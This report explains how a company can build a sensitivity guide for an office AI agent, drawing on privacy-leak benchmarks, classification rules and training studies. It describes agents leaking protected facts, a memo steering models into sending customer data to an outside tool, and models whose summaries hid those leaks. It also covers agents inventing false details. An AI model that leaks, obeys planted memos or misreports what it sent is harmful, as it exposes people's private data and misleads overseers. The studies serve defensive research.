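Each task has what Guo and colleagues call a contract, which is close to a small sensitivity guide. It lists the people involved, the person the agent works for, the facts to protect, whom each fact is about and who must not receive it. It also lists facts that the agent may use freely, which are enough to finish the task without leaking protected ones. A language model drafted the contracts. The researchers then had a model play three characters with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and kept a protected fact only if the model judged sharing it to be wrong in all three roles. They also had a model check each contract against the text of a privacy law or regulation.

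The agents never saw the contracts. The researchers reworded the agents' instructions to make leaks more likely without asking for anything protected. For instance, an instruction might request a self-contained briefing or the exact wording of a source. In one task, a recruiting coordinator wants the agent to email an engineering manager about the candidates for a job. The manager is allowed to know each candidate's progress and qualifications, but not that one candidate disclosed a criminal record during screening. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included the criminal record in the email. The manager was a proper recipient for the rest of the message, which probably makes this kind of mistake easy.

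Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, which combined eight models with four frameworks, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Each agent attempted every task five times. These are seven of the 12:

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
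| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of the agents were good at the work, so competence doesn't explain the differences in leaks. The framework mattered too. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. These figures don't measure the share of an office's messages that would contain a leak, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked.

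The differences between types of information are more useful for writing a guide. Averaged over the 12 agents, the leak rate was 17.1% for credit card information and 29.4% for US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents also leaked medical conditions less often than general personal information. A card number looks secret wherever it appears, but whether a hotel booking is sensitive depends on who reads about it. This evidence suggests that the company should worry less about the diagnosis than about facts that look like ordinary business. AgentCIScope covers only personal information, so it has no figure for contract prices, but a price in an email thread seems more like a booking than a card number.

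### What agents do when someone tells them the rule

AgentCIScope shows how agents behave with no guide. Two months earlier, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that mostly did have a rule. The improper recipient was an outside tool that drafts product offers, and each model had to fill in a request to it. The model could read an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but was not authorised to pass them on. In most sessions, the model's materials included a memo claiming, with varying insistence, that the tool needed these details.

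The researchers ran five models through 24 sessions each, with four versions of the privacy rule. They captured the requests on their own machine, so the results show what the models tried to send.

| Rule the model received | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Do not send these four facts unless authorised | 14 of 30 (47%) |
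| Do not send them for this purpose or to this destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 (27%) |

General advice to share less made little difference, if any. Naming the facts seems to have helped, and the version that mentioned purpose and destination did best. But that version also included an instruction to put the rule above any memo, so the experiment can't show whether a purpose field helps on its own.

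The average also combines very different results. Neither of the two DeepSeek models leaked under the strictest rule, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions under that rule, the same as with no rule. Six sessions is a very small sample, and all three Claude models are older than the ones in AgentCIScope. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers could extract a usable request from only 14 of its replies, so its true rate may be higher.

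When a model leaked, it leaked on average 3.25 of the four facts it had. The text around the request was also a poor guide to what the request contained. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never used the wording that the researchers counted as admitting an exception to the rule, so a manager who read only the agent's summary of its work would have seen nothing wrong.

The price entry lets the agent send a contract to the auditor for the yearly audit. Anybody can write "for the yearly audit" in an email, so the agent has a reason not to take a correspondent's word for the purpose.

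### Fixed labels or judgement in context

The case for fixed recipients and purposes is that an auditor or a program can compare a message with the rows in the entry and find a violation without reconstructing the agent's reasoning. The AgentCIScope results support this indirectly. Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each agent had leaked information, and it agreed with a human annotator on 92% of 50 sampled tasks. They attribute its accuracy largely to the clear contracts, which had to spell out beforehand who must not receive what.

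One objection to these labels is that they are coarse. "The employee's own manager" is usually a sensible recipient for the medical reason behind an absence, but not if the employee is off sick because of that manager's bullying. A personnel officer would notice this, but the table has no row for it and probably never will. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Say Something Else* that fixed filtering rules alone cannot handle privacy, because a detail that is fine to share with a close friend may be risky to give a manager. They want the agent to work out how much information the message's purpose requires and reveal no more.

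Their own results show a risk that an agent left to find whatever reply satisfies the recipient will lie. They compared three ways of protecting a private detail: leaving it out, making it vaguer, and replacing it with a plausible false one. Across 792 scenarios and seven models, the false detail had the best combined score for privacy and usefulness, at 0.76. Leaving the detail out scored 0.73, making it vaguer scored 0.66, and not protecting it scored 0.69. Someone who wants a day off for a job interview, for example, would give the supervisor an invented reason. People do that on their own behalf, but an agent that falsely tells a supplier the project's manager is at a wedding has lied in the company's name.

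But Xiao and colleagues also found a weakness in approved wording. After two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions, another model could guess more of the details exactly. The share it guessed rose by 8.3 percentage points when the agent had left the detail out, 11.8 when it had been vague, and 3.9 when it had given a false detail. Someone who is told "Away until 14 March" may reply "nothing serious, I hope?", so the entry should also include an answer to that.

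People also disagree about the norms that a good judge would apply. In the AgentCIScope check, the annotator accepted 94.3% of 157 decisions to protect a fact, but thought that hotel staff might reasonably know some of a guest's preferences and that a scholarship committee might see detailed academic results. Both disputes are about recipient and purpose. The first also casts some doubt on the 84.7% leak rate for preferences, since a few of those leaks may be disclosures that a reasonable person would allow. The 94.3% figure overstates agreement, because the researchers had already dropped facts on which the three characters disagreed. The test therefore omits most of the contested cases, where labels and judgement would differ most.

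Disagreement counts against both approaches, but I think it counts less against a written row, which at least shows whose answer the agent is using. An employee who thinks the manager shouldn't know the reason for an absence can take that up with the head of personnel. The employee can't easily argue with a judgement that the agent made in one email and might make differently tomorrow.

### Using both

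A company can use labels for whatever a program can check and leave the rest to the agent's judgement, as long as the agent may narrow a permission but never widen it. Suppose the agent is preparing a note for the absent employee's manager about the employee's return to work.

First, software identifies the recipient and the purpose from records that correspondents can't alter, such as the staff directory, the customer database and the agent's current task. Dong and colleagues propose the same principle for tools. The software takes the destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, and ignores any claims about either in the text. Then the agent decides whether its draft reveals a protected item and looks for a matching row. There is a row for the manager, so the agent may include the reason. If the agent has also read a complaint of bullying against that manager,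 it should leave the reason out and ask the head of personnel. It may not share the reason with the rest of the team, even if it means well.

Before the note goes out, a separate program inspects the actual message, including attachments and the fields of any tool request, and blocks any item without a matching row. It records the item, recipient, purpose and row so someone can check the decision later. In the design by Dong and colleagues, this check considers where a fact came from, the fact itself, the purpose, the destination and the field that would carry it. An office must also check whom the fact is about, because a customer's buyer may see that customer's price but not other customers' prices.

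The evidence for such a program is thin. Dong and colleagues tested theirs on 12 saved sessions. It blocked all 12 requests that copied the customer's profile, and in a second check it blocked nine forbidden requests and let three permitted ones through. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that it can handle an office's email. It recognises exact values and derived values that someone has registered in advance. If a certain income always puts a customer in the "premium" tier, for example, the program can allow the word "premium" in a request about financing and block it in one about marketing. It doesn't recognise paraphrases in general. If the agent writes to the supplier that the project's manager "will be on crutches for a while", a program that looks for the recorded diagnosis will let the sentence through.

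## Applying the guide to new text

A program that looks for recorded words will miss "on crutches for a while", so the office agent has to recognise that the phrase reveals the medical reason. Government staff make the same kind of judgement whenever they classify derivatively, and a company can copy most of their procedure.

### From a sentence to a marking

The engineer with the radar report begins by dividing it into portions. Under the federal marking rules in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, a portion is ordinarily a paragraph, but titles, tables, charts and bullet points count too. If the bullets in a list have different levels, the engineer marks each one separately, so that one Secret bullet doesn't make its neighbours Secret. A link takes its level from its own text, whatever page it leads to. The office agent therefore needs to protect a link to a file called "knee operation"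 even if the supplier can't open the file.

Dividing a document into small portions leaves more of it free to share, but it also lets a writer split a secret into pieces that each look harmless. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) prohibits staff at the nuclear weapons laboratory from dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified.

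The engineer then looks for entries that cover each portion. The *Derivative Classification Training Job Aid*, a handout for Defense Department staff and contractors, prohibits working from memory or from "general rules" about broad classes of information. It allows only three sources: a guide, a properly marked document, or the form that sets out a contract's security requirements. So an engineer who has marked radar reports for ten years still has to look up the range. One portion may fall under several entries, and the department tells users to find all of them. If the information belongs to another agency, users must check whether that agency has issued a guide.

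Few portions repeat a guide entry word for word, and rewording classified information doesn't declassify it. The training handout rightly advises caution when paraphrasing but doesn't offer much of a method. Sinkula's more useful test is whether the text contains information that is "in substance" the same as what the guide describes as classified. A reader can work out the range from the engineer's sentence about losing the aircraft a kilometre further out, even though it doesn't include the word "range".

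One way to apply that test is to identify what the recipient would learn from the sentence and compare it with the entry. "On crutches" and "can't drive until May" both fail. The agent needs some idea of what the recipient already knows, which a list of forbidden words can't supply.

The engineer puts a symbol in front of each portion, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for Unclassified, and marks the top and bottom of the document with the highest level used. A short block of text records who classified the document, when its protection ends, and which guide or source the decision came from, with its date. If there are several sources, the engineer writes "Multiple Sources" and attaches a list. The reason for the original decision stays in the guide, where a reader can look it up.

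Unclear cases go to the office that manages classification. The engineer has to date a rough draft, mark it with the highest classification level of its contents and protect it at that level, but the draft needs full markings only once it leaves the office that produced it, goes into permanent files or is more than 180 days old.

The office agent has a harder job in one respect, because hardly anything it reads carries a marking. Federal rules forbid using an unmarked wiki or blog as a source for derivative classification. They also require a database that can't determine the level of a search result to show the highest level of anything it contains, with a warning to consult the guide instead. A company's email is much like that database, so the agent should base its decisions on the guide. It should treat its own old summaries the same way, since an earlier run may have missed something.

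### The most restrictive instruction wins

Many documents draw on sources with different classification levels and end dates. The document's overall level is the highest level of any portion, and its end date is the latest date from any source. Anyone who holds the document has its most sensitive paragraph, so the whole document must be stored as securely as that paragraph requires.

Because the writer picks the level and the date separately, a report's marking can be stricter than that of any of its sources. Suppose a report uses one source that is Secret until 2030 and another that is Confidential until 2045. The report's front page will read Secret until 2045, although no official decided that anything in it should be Secret after 2030.

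The rule can raise protection but never lower it. Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, in *DISC*, a paper about a collection of declassified documents, write it as an inequality:

level of a document ≥ highest level of any paragraph in it

The sign allows for combinations that are more sensitive than their parts. Adding harmless paragraphs never lowers the level, so levels tend to rise as people write documents from other documents. Suppose 5% of a company's emails contain a Restricted fact, and the agent summarises 20 unrelated ones without leaving anything out. The chance that the summary contains a Restricted fact is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that combines ten such summaries will almost certainly contain a Restricted fact.

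Missing dates also extend classification. If a source gives no end date, the writer counts 25 years from the source's date, or from the day of writing if the source is undated. A document written in 2026 that quotes a memo written in 1995 but left undated can therefore stay classified until 2051. An email reply takes the marking of the whole thread, including attachments, so even a reply that says only "Thanks" is marked Secret if the thread is Secret.

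Portion markings, which show the classification of each part of a document, are the main limit on classification spreading to new text. They let a later writer who needs only the unclassified paragraphs copy those and leave the rest. An agency can ask for permission to skip the markings, but the eCFR says administrative burden alone will ordinarily not justify this. A document without them must carry a warning against using it as a source. The training handout also encourages writers to move classified material into an addendum, or to produce an unclassified version, whenever practicable.

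The rule gives an odd result when a company applies it to lists of recipients, because no list ranks above another the way Secret ranks above Confidential. A summary containing both a customer's price and an employee's diagnosis could go only to people named in both entries, and usually there aren't any.

A government writer often doesn't know who will read a document, so it makes sense to mark the text first and then restrict who can read it. The agent knows who it is writing to, so it should first leave out whatever that reader isn't allowed to see, then apply the most restrictive instruction to what remains.

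### One email thread

Suppose the account manager and the project's manager have been emailing about a customer's order for pumps. The account manager asks the agent to send a summary of the thread to the warehouse supervisor, who has to plan the delivery. The thread contains information covered by three of the guide's six entries: the contract price, the medical reason for an absence and the dates of an absence.

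| Sentence in the thread | Entry | Decision | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer needs all 1,200 pumps by 28 March." | None | Keep. The supervisor can already see this in the order system. | "The customer needs all 1,200 pumps by 28 March." |
| "The order comes to £84,000." | Contract price (Restricted) | Leave out. The supervisor is not a listed recipient. | None |
| "My knee operation is on Monday, so I'm away until 14 March." | Medical reason (Restricted); dates of absence (Working) | Split. Keep the date and drop the cause. | "The project's manager is away until 14 March." |
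| "I'll be on crutches for a while, so somebody else should do the site visit on 20 March." | Medical reason (Restricted) | Drop the cause. | "Somebody else should do the site visit on 20 March." |
| "The buyer told me privately they may close the Hull depot, so check the address before anything leaves." | None | Leave out the closure and ask the head of sales. | "Please check the delivery address before anything leaves." |

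Dividing the £84,000 total by 1,200 pumps gives the contract price, £70 a pump. A program that searched the summary for "£70" would find nothing. The agent couldn't solve the problem by omitting only the quantity, because the supervisor already has it.

The sentence about the site visit is harder to judge. The visit falls after the manager's return, so the supervisor might wonder why the manager isn't going. But the absence could have many ordinary explanations, and the supervisor may need to let somebody else into the warehouse that day, so the agent keeps the sentence but leaves out the reason.

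No entry in the guide covers the depot. But the buyer shared the news in confidence, and it concerns a plan the customer hasn't announced, so the agent has two reasons to stop. It can still tell the supervisor to check the address, which is the useful part. The head of sales's answer then becomes an entry on customers' plans.

The agent leaves a record of what it did:

| Part of the record | Content |
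|---|---|
| Recipient and purpose | The warehouse supervisor, to plan the delivery |
| Source | The email thread about the pump order |
| Entries applied | Contract price, medical reason and dates of absence, from the guide dated 1 March |
| Overall level | Working, because of the absence date |
| Limit carried forward | Permission to share the absence date ends on the employee's return |
| Left out | One figure that reveals a price; two references to a medical reason |
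| Referred | A customer's unannounced plan, to the head of sales |

The guide's date lets an auditor judge the decision by the entries in force at the time. If somebody asks the agent in April to forward the same summary, the permission to share the absence date will have expired, so the agent has to remove the sentence that gives the date before forwarding the summary.

The record leaves out the protected facts themselves, but anyone who reads "two references to a medical reason" learns that the absence was medical. The record should therefore go to the guide owners and auditors, not into the folder with the summary.

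If the agent had given the whole thread the marking of its most restricted parts, only the account manager, who already had the thread, would have been allowed to read the result. The supervisor would have received nothing and might have sent the pumps to Hull.

### Learning from old markings

Researchers who want to automate derivative classification have often trained models on documents that people have already marked. Gelbard and Hamilton did this in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, using the declassified papers that Bass and colleagues had collected. Their best results came from DeBERTa, a language model they trained to choose a document's classification level.

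They judged the models partly by recall. For Top Secret, recall is the share of the Top Secret documents that the model labels Top Secret. Precision is the share of the documents it labels Top Secret that really are. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. These measures are better than accuracy when one level is rare. If 5 documents in 100 are Top Secret, a model that never uses that label can still be right 95% of the time, but its recall for Top Secret is zero.

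DeBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and its recall on Top Secret was over 70%. Older methods were about as accurate overall but found fewer of the Top Secret documents, the class that matters most. DeBERTa would still give nearly three in ten Top Secret documents a lower marking, which is too many for a security officer to let it work alone.

The deeper problem is that the right answer in this test is whatever level somebody stamped on the document decades ago. The archive behind the dataset held 2,459 documents about American policy on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines between 1960 and 1998. Bass and colleagues removed duplicates, documents of unknown level and documents in which censors had blacked out passages. That last exclusion was necessary, but it left the training data without the documents whose contents were still sensitive enough to censor. The text came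 from scans and contains errors such as "sold to fran" for "sold to Iran". Each document also has a single level, so the model isn't told which paragraph required it.

Old documents can also contain text that reveals their classification. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studied American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks and found leftover markings, including paragraph codes such as "(S)", statements of the cable's classification, and repeated distribution notices. A simple model based on word counts sorted the cables into sensitive and non-sensitive with 99.0% accuracy when those markings were present, and with 86.26% accuracy on a cleaned set of 16,000 cables.

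Zainab and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the markings. The cleaned set was also a different sample, with nearly equal numbers of sensitive and non-sensitive cables, so the markings may not explain all of it. Even so, a good part of the 99% score came from reading the markings, which makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. The best model on the cleaned set, a language model called BERT, scored 89.14%, only about three percentage points above the word counts, and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

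Even a model that learned the old markings perfectly would learn their mistakes, and trained reviewers don't always agree on the right level. It would also be slow to learn about changes. If the guide owner makes an item open tomorrow, thousands of old documents will still train the model to protect it. A company that trained its agent on past emails would have a further problem, because those emails record only what staff sent, including things they should have kept to themselves. Gelbard and Hamilton acknowledge that human labels are uncertain and suggest that future work also give models the official guidelines.

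### Starting from the written rules

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes a test of both approaches at Sandia National Laboratories, another nuclear weapons laboratory. One model had learned from marked documents. The other used a map of concepts that its developers had built from the classification guide, and displayed the rules that a text had triggered. The researchers studied how seeing the models' suggestions affected derivative classifiers' decisions.

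In the first experiment, 14 people judged 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Correct suggestions raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. People did worst when the trained model appeared to label a classified excerpt "unclassified" and list the terms behind its verdict. Their accuracy was then 25% lower than with no suggestion. The guide-based model's wrong "unclassified" verdicts, which came without an explanation, produced no significant drop. Stites and colleagues attribute the drop to the explanation. That is plausible, but people also thought they were using a different model in each condition.

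In the second experiment, seven people reviewed whole documents of up to 113 pages using an interactive copy of the guide. Correct suggestions from the guide-based model doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their time by 42%, while wrong ones made no clear difference. With so few people, the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Still, a company that has someone check an agent's drafts should probably show that person the relevant guide entries, and be wary of letting the agent argue that nothing in the draft is sensitive.

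In a project for the Pentagon, the University of Maryland has tried to connect written rules to models more directly. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* reports a June 2024 talk by J.D. Smith, who ran the records and declassification division at the Pentagon's Washington Headquarters Services. Smith said the breakthrough was "the mapping of business rules to contextual understanding models". In Smith's example, a model has to distinguish an agriculture document about a kiloton of grain from a defence document that uses "kiloton" for a nuclear weapon.

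Smith called the result a proof of concept, and the example is easy because any current language model can tell grain from warheads. It is harder to notice that an innocent-looking account of a test flight reveals a radar's range, and the grain example doesn't show whether the Maryland models could do that.

The Maryland team also tested its software on 2 million recipes. *Data Security, Fully Baked* (Krakower, 2024) explains that the software looked for steps that similar dishes share, such as the flour, egg and seasoning in chicken parmesan, chicken katsu and schnitzel. Experts could then debate whether each step belonged in the ideal recipe. The plan was to extract common rules in the same way from the Pentagon's more than 1,000 classification and declassification guides. That would help people write guides, which is a different task from applying them. The results would also be harder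 to check for guides than for recipes. If two guides have different rules for radars, one guide may be wrong, or the radars may differ in a way that matters, and counting how many guides share a rule won't show which explanation is right.

David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Navy, was less hopeful in Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*. Officials ask for an assistant that pops up while they write and suggests classifying a paragraph, but "It turns out, it's really hard," Broyles said. Guides can't specify every case, so people must decide whether a general statement covers the text in front of them. Guides also tend to list what needs protection but not why. Broyles had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, what information about satellites needs protecting, and was most impressed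 that it gave reasons, such as that orbital parameters could help someone track the satellite.

Models have improved greatly since Bard, so Broyles's view that generative AI had changed "not much" is out of date as a description of their abilities. But a better model still can't determine why an official protected a particular item. The Pentagon's 2025 manual partly addresses this complaint by requiring the "Value" and "Damage" statements, but no entry can list every sentence that might reveal a range.

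### Machine-readable guides

The 2025 manual also takes first steps towards guides that software can use. Officials must send a machine-readable copy of each guide to the Defense Technical Information Center, which keeps the Pentagon's index of guides. At a minimum, a single Excel workbook must contain every part of the guide that people use to reach a decision, including the classification tables, the tables on combinations and any thresholds. The workbook must match the version for human readers and add nothing to it. DoD expects to issue more instructions as the technology develops.

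A spreadsheet is a modest start because it lets a program find the row about maximum range, but a person or program must still compare the row's English description with the sentence being checked. The requirement that both versions of the guide match is the part most worth copying. If a company keeps one guide for staff and a differently worded one for the agent, the two will diverge, and nobody will be sure which one the owner approved.

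The Air Force has gone further with Battering Ram, a tool that converts paper guides into a database. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, described it in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* while it was still being built. He complained that guide writers can't easily compare their work with other guides, because most are on paper, and that some entries let the same item be anything from unclassified to Top Secret. He wanted the database to record the conditions for each level. The 2025 manual already bans such ranges, so part of the work is updating old guides to meet current rules.

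### ACME and the Pentagon's pilot

Battering Ram has since become part of a larger effort, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that on 28 August 2026 the Air Force gave companies a week to say what they could offer. It wanted AI-assisted software to manage classification rules and digital guidance throughout their life cycle, so that the armed services could share data faster during joint operations.

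On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot deployment of ACME, to begin within six months under the Air Force's top civilian official, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). In his memo, Feinberg blamed current procedures for incorrect classifications, data trapped in separate systems, and delays in releasing information to the public. The problems listed in the August notice were outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. By 24 November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

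If the pilot succeeds, ACME is supposed to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. This could mean that ACME would store the decisions officials make, which would make it a very good guide, or that it would make some of those decisions itself. Lawrence notes that specially designated human officials have always been responsible for making these decisions.

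Existing rules support the narrower reading. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), its general manual on information security, lists original classification among the inherently governmental functions, which the department can't hand to a contractor. The list also includes deciding to declassify something, but not following a guide's instruction to declassify it. This distinction was written for contractors, but it works for software too. ACME can apply an entry that an official has signed, and perhaps draft one for an official to consider. The company's agent can do the same with the entry on customers' plans, as long as the head of sales approves it before the agent relies on it.

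Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification and trapped data. Wallin thought most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. For the rest, he worried that AI might misclassify information faster than people do, with nobody catching the mistake. Allies might receive secrets sooner but protect them badly, and an adversary might piece together information from many separate releases. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

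Errors can spread faster through a single reference. When the Pentagon's guides are scattered across hundreds of offices, a bad entry mostly affects the people who use that guide. In ACME, the same entry could affect every document on the subject within a day. A correction would reach new documents just as quickly, but the department would still have to find those that people had already marked or released under the old entry. To do that, it would need each document to cite the entry and its date.

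## Getting the guide into the model

The company can put the whole guide in the agent's instructions, look up the entries each task needs, train the model on cases the guide owners have decided, or have separate software check what the agent reads and sends. These methods differ in cost and reliability, and even more in what happens when an owner changes an entry. For example, if the company announces its acquisition at 9:00 a.m., the target's name no longer needs protection, and by 9:05 the agent should be able to answer a customer who asks about the purchase.

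### The whole guide in the instructions

The simplest method is to paste the guide into the text that the model receives before every task. If the finance director edits an entry, the agent's next message follows the new version. An auditor can also see which entries the agent had.

The drawback is that the model processes the guide again for every task. A full entry like the one on acquisitions takes about 250 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and providers charge for), so 200 entries would take about 50,000. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies' policy prompts have already reached that size.

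An agent may not follow the guide even when it has it. Liu and colleagues generated policy documents with conditions nested one, two or three levels deep. With five types of task, an agent running Qwen-3-32B completed 82% of tasks at one level of nesting, 62% at two and 53% at three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate fell from 75% to 35% to 6%. Both models are old now, but people also find entries without nested exceptions easier to follow, so there is little reason to write nested ones.

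Newer models also make mistakes when following a policy in their instructions. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave agents an airline's rules and ran 50 simulated customer-service tasks four times each. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four runs on 46% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. Most of the failures came on tasks where the agent had to act after completing certain steps. On the 24 tasks where it had to refuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four runs on 23 and GPT 5.4 on 18. The refusal results are mildly encouraging for a sensitivity guide, which consists largely of prohibitions, although refusing a refund is easier than noticing that a sentence reveals a diagnosis.

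General instructions to protect privacy work less well. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. Telling models to be privacy-conscious didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

Making the model consider each fact separately seems to help. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that tells the model to decide, before it answers, whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Lan's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), has the fullest results. On the PrivacyLens tests, the prompt reduced the share of helpful replies that leaked something from 35.9%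 to 25.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 38.2% to 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could adapt this by having the agent name the guide entry that covers each fact before it writes the message. About a quarter of the helpful replies still leaked something, though, so the prompt isn't enough for information the company really needs to protect.

### Retrieving the entries a task needs

Software can search the guide and give the agent perhaps ten of its 200 entries, which cuts the guide's share of the prompt from 50,000 tokens to 2,500. Updating is nearly as quick as before, provided the search index picks up the finance director's edit.

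The question an agent receives may not show which entries it will need. When the supplier asks why a delivery is late, the question doesn't mention health, staff or acquisitions. A search based on it would return entries about deliveries, and the agent would then open the project folder and read about the manager's surgery. So the software should search again using the contents of each file the agent opens, and once more using the finished draft. Each search adds some delay but gives the software another chance to find the right entry.

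If the search misses an entry, the agent can't tell that the entry exists. An agent that holds back anything it can't match to an entry will then ask an unnecessary question, which is annoying but harmless. It is dangerous for the search to return only one of two related entries, such as the one that marks the company's acquisitions as Open without the one that restricts the names of possible targets. The guide should therefore store such entries together, so that a search returns both or neither.

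Liu and colleagues assume that a search or routing system will select the right policy for each request, but they don't test one. A company can test its own system by taking a hundred past tasks, having the guide owners mark which entries applied to each, and counting how many of those entries the search returns. If there are only a few Restricted entries, the company can also put all of them in the agent's permanent instructions and search only for the rest.

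### Training on decided cases

Training changes the model itself, so the guide no longer has to appear in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same request, a program or another model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 729 cases, of which 590 were for training. Each has a task, some facts that the task requires and some that would be improper to share, all mixed together without labels. If the reply has the right format, its score is:

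score = (required items included ÷ all required items) − (restricted items included ÷ all restricted items)

A perfect reply scores 1. A reply that shares everything scores 0, and so does one that shares nothing, which stops the model from doing well by keeping quiet. These are the results on the test cases for four of the six models:

| Model | No restricted item, before and after training | All required items and no restricted item, before and after |
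|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

There were only 73 test cases, and GPT-4 had written those too. More convincingly, the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has longer records and a different format. The share of Mistral's helpful replies that leaked information fell from 52.1% to 29.6%, compared with 46.6% when the researchers changed only the prompt.

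The score depends on keywords, which Lan acknowledges is coarse. A response that says "on crutches for a while" would still get a full score, so this training could even teach a model to paraphrase secrets.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, score what a reader could work out instead. Their agent acts for someone in a negotiation, a complaint or an application, and has that person's private record. A second model plays the other side. It hasn't seen the record, and it writes down every private fact it can infer from the agent's reply. A third model compares those guesses with the truth and also judges how far the reply advanced the task. The reward is:

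reward = U − 0.5 × L

U is usefulness and L is leakage, each from 0 to 1. Leaking a more serious secret counts up to three times as much as leaking a minor one. A fully useful reply that leaks everything earns 0.5, while a useless reply that leaks nothing earns 0. That may be tolerable when the secret is a flexible moving date, but a company training an agent to protect diagnoses should penalize leakage much more heavily.

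The researchers built 10,298 examples, some of them about resisting manipulation, and trained three small models. They also tried simply instructing models to be loyal. The table gives the leakage score in each condition:

| Model | Original | Instructed to be loyal | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
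| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | Not trained |

Usefulness rose in all three trained models, so the improvement didn't come from simply refusing to share information. False or misleading statements appeared at similar rates before and after training, in at most 3.1% of replies. Most of the gain also remained when a different model played the other side. When the trained models did leak, they had often added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, an office agent might properly decline to pay a supplier early but then reveal that the budget won't be approved until April.

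Huang and colleagues left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, but a company has to cover them. An agent that has learned to protect the company from whoever is writing might treat an employee who asks for their own file as an opponent. That would contradict the guide's personnel entries, but the agent may never have practised applying them.

Training is worst at handling changes such as Monday's announcement. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-32B on a policy, which shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%, and then gave it a changed policy to follow. At best, a trained version completed 25% of tasks when the change affected part of the old policy and 8% when it replaced the whole policy. The original model completed 53% with the policy in its instructions. So a company that had trained its agent to hide the target's name couldn't rely on a note saying that the name was now public.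 Lan suggests changing the lists of required and restricted items, which is easy, but the model then needs retraining.

Another obstacle is the number of cases that training requires. With three levels of nesting, Liu and colleagues needed 30,000 worked examples to reach 47%, below the 53% they got from the prompt. A company with a few hundred employees won't have 30,000 decided cases, but it can have a model invent some. Invented cases are also safer, because a model can repeat private text from its training data. Training makes more sense for habits that will still be right next year, such as leaving out unrequested details, than for the name of this year's target.

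### Checking what the agent reads

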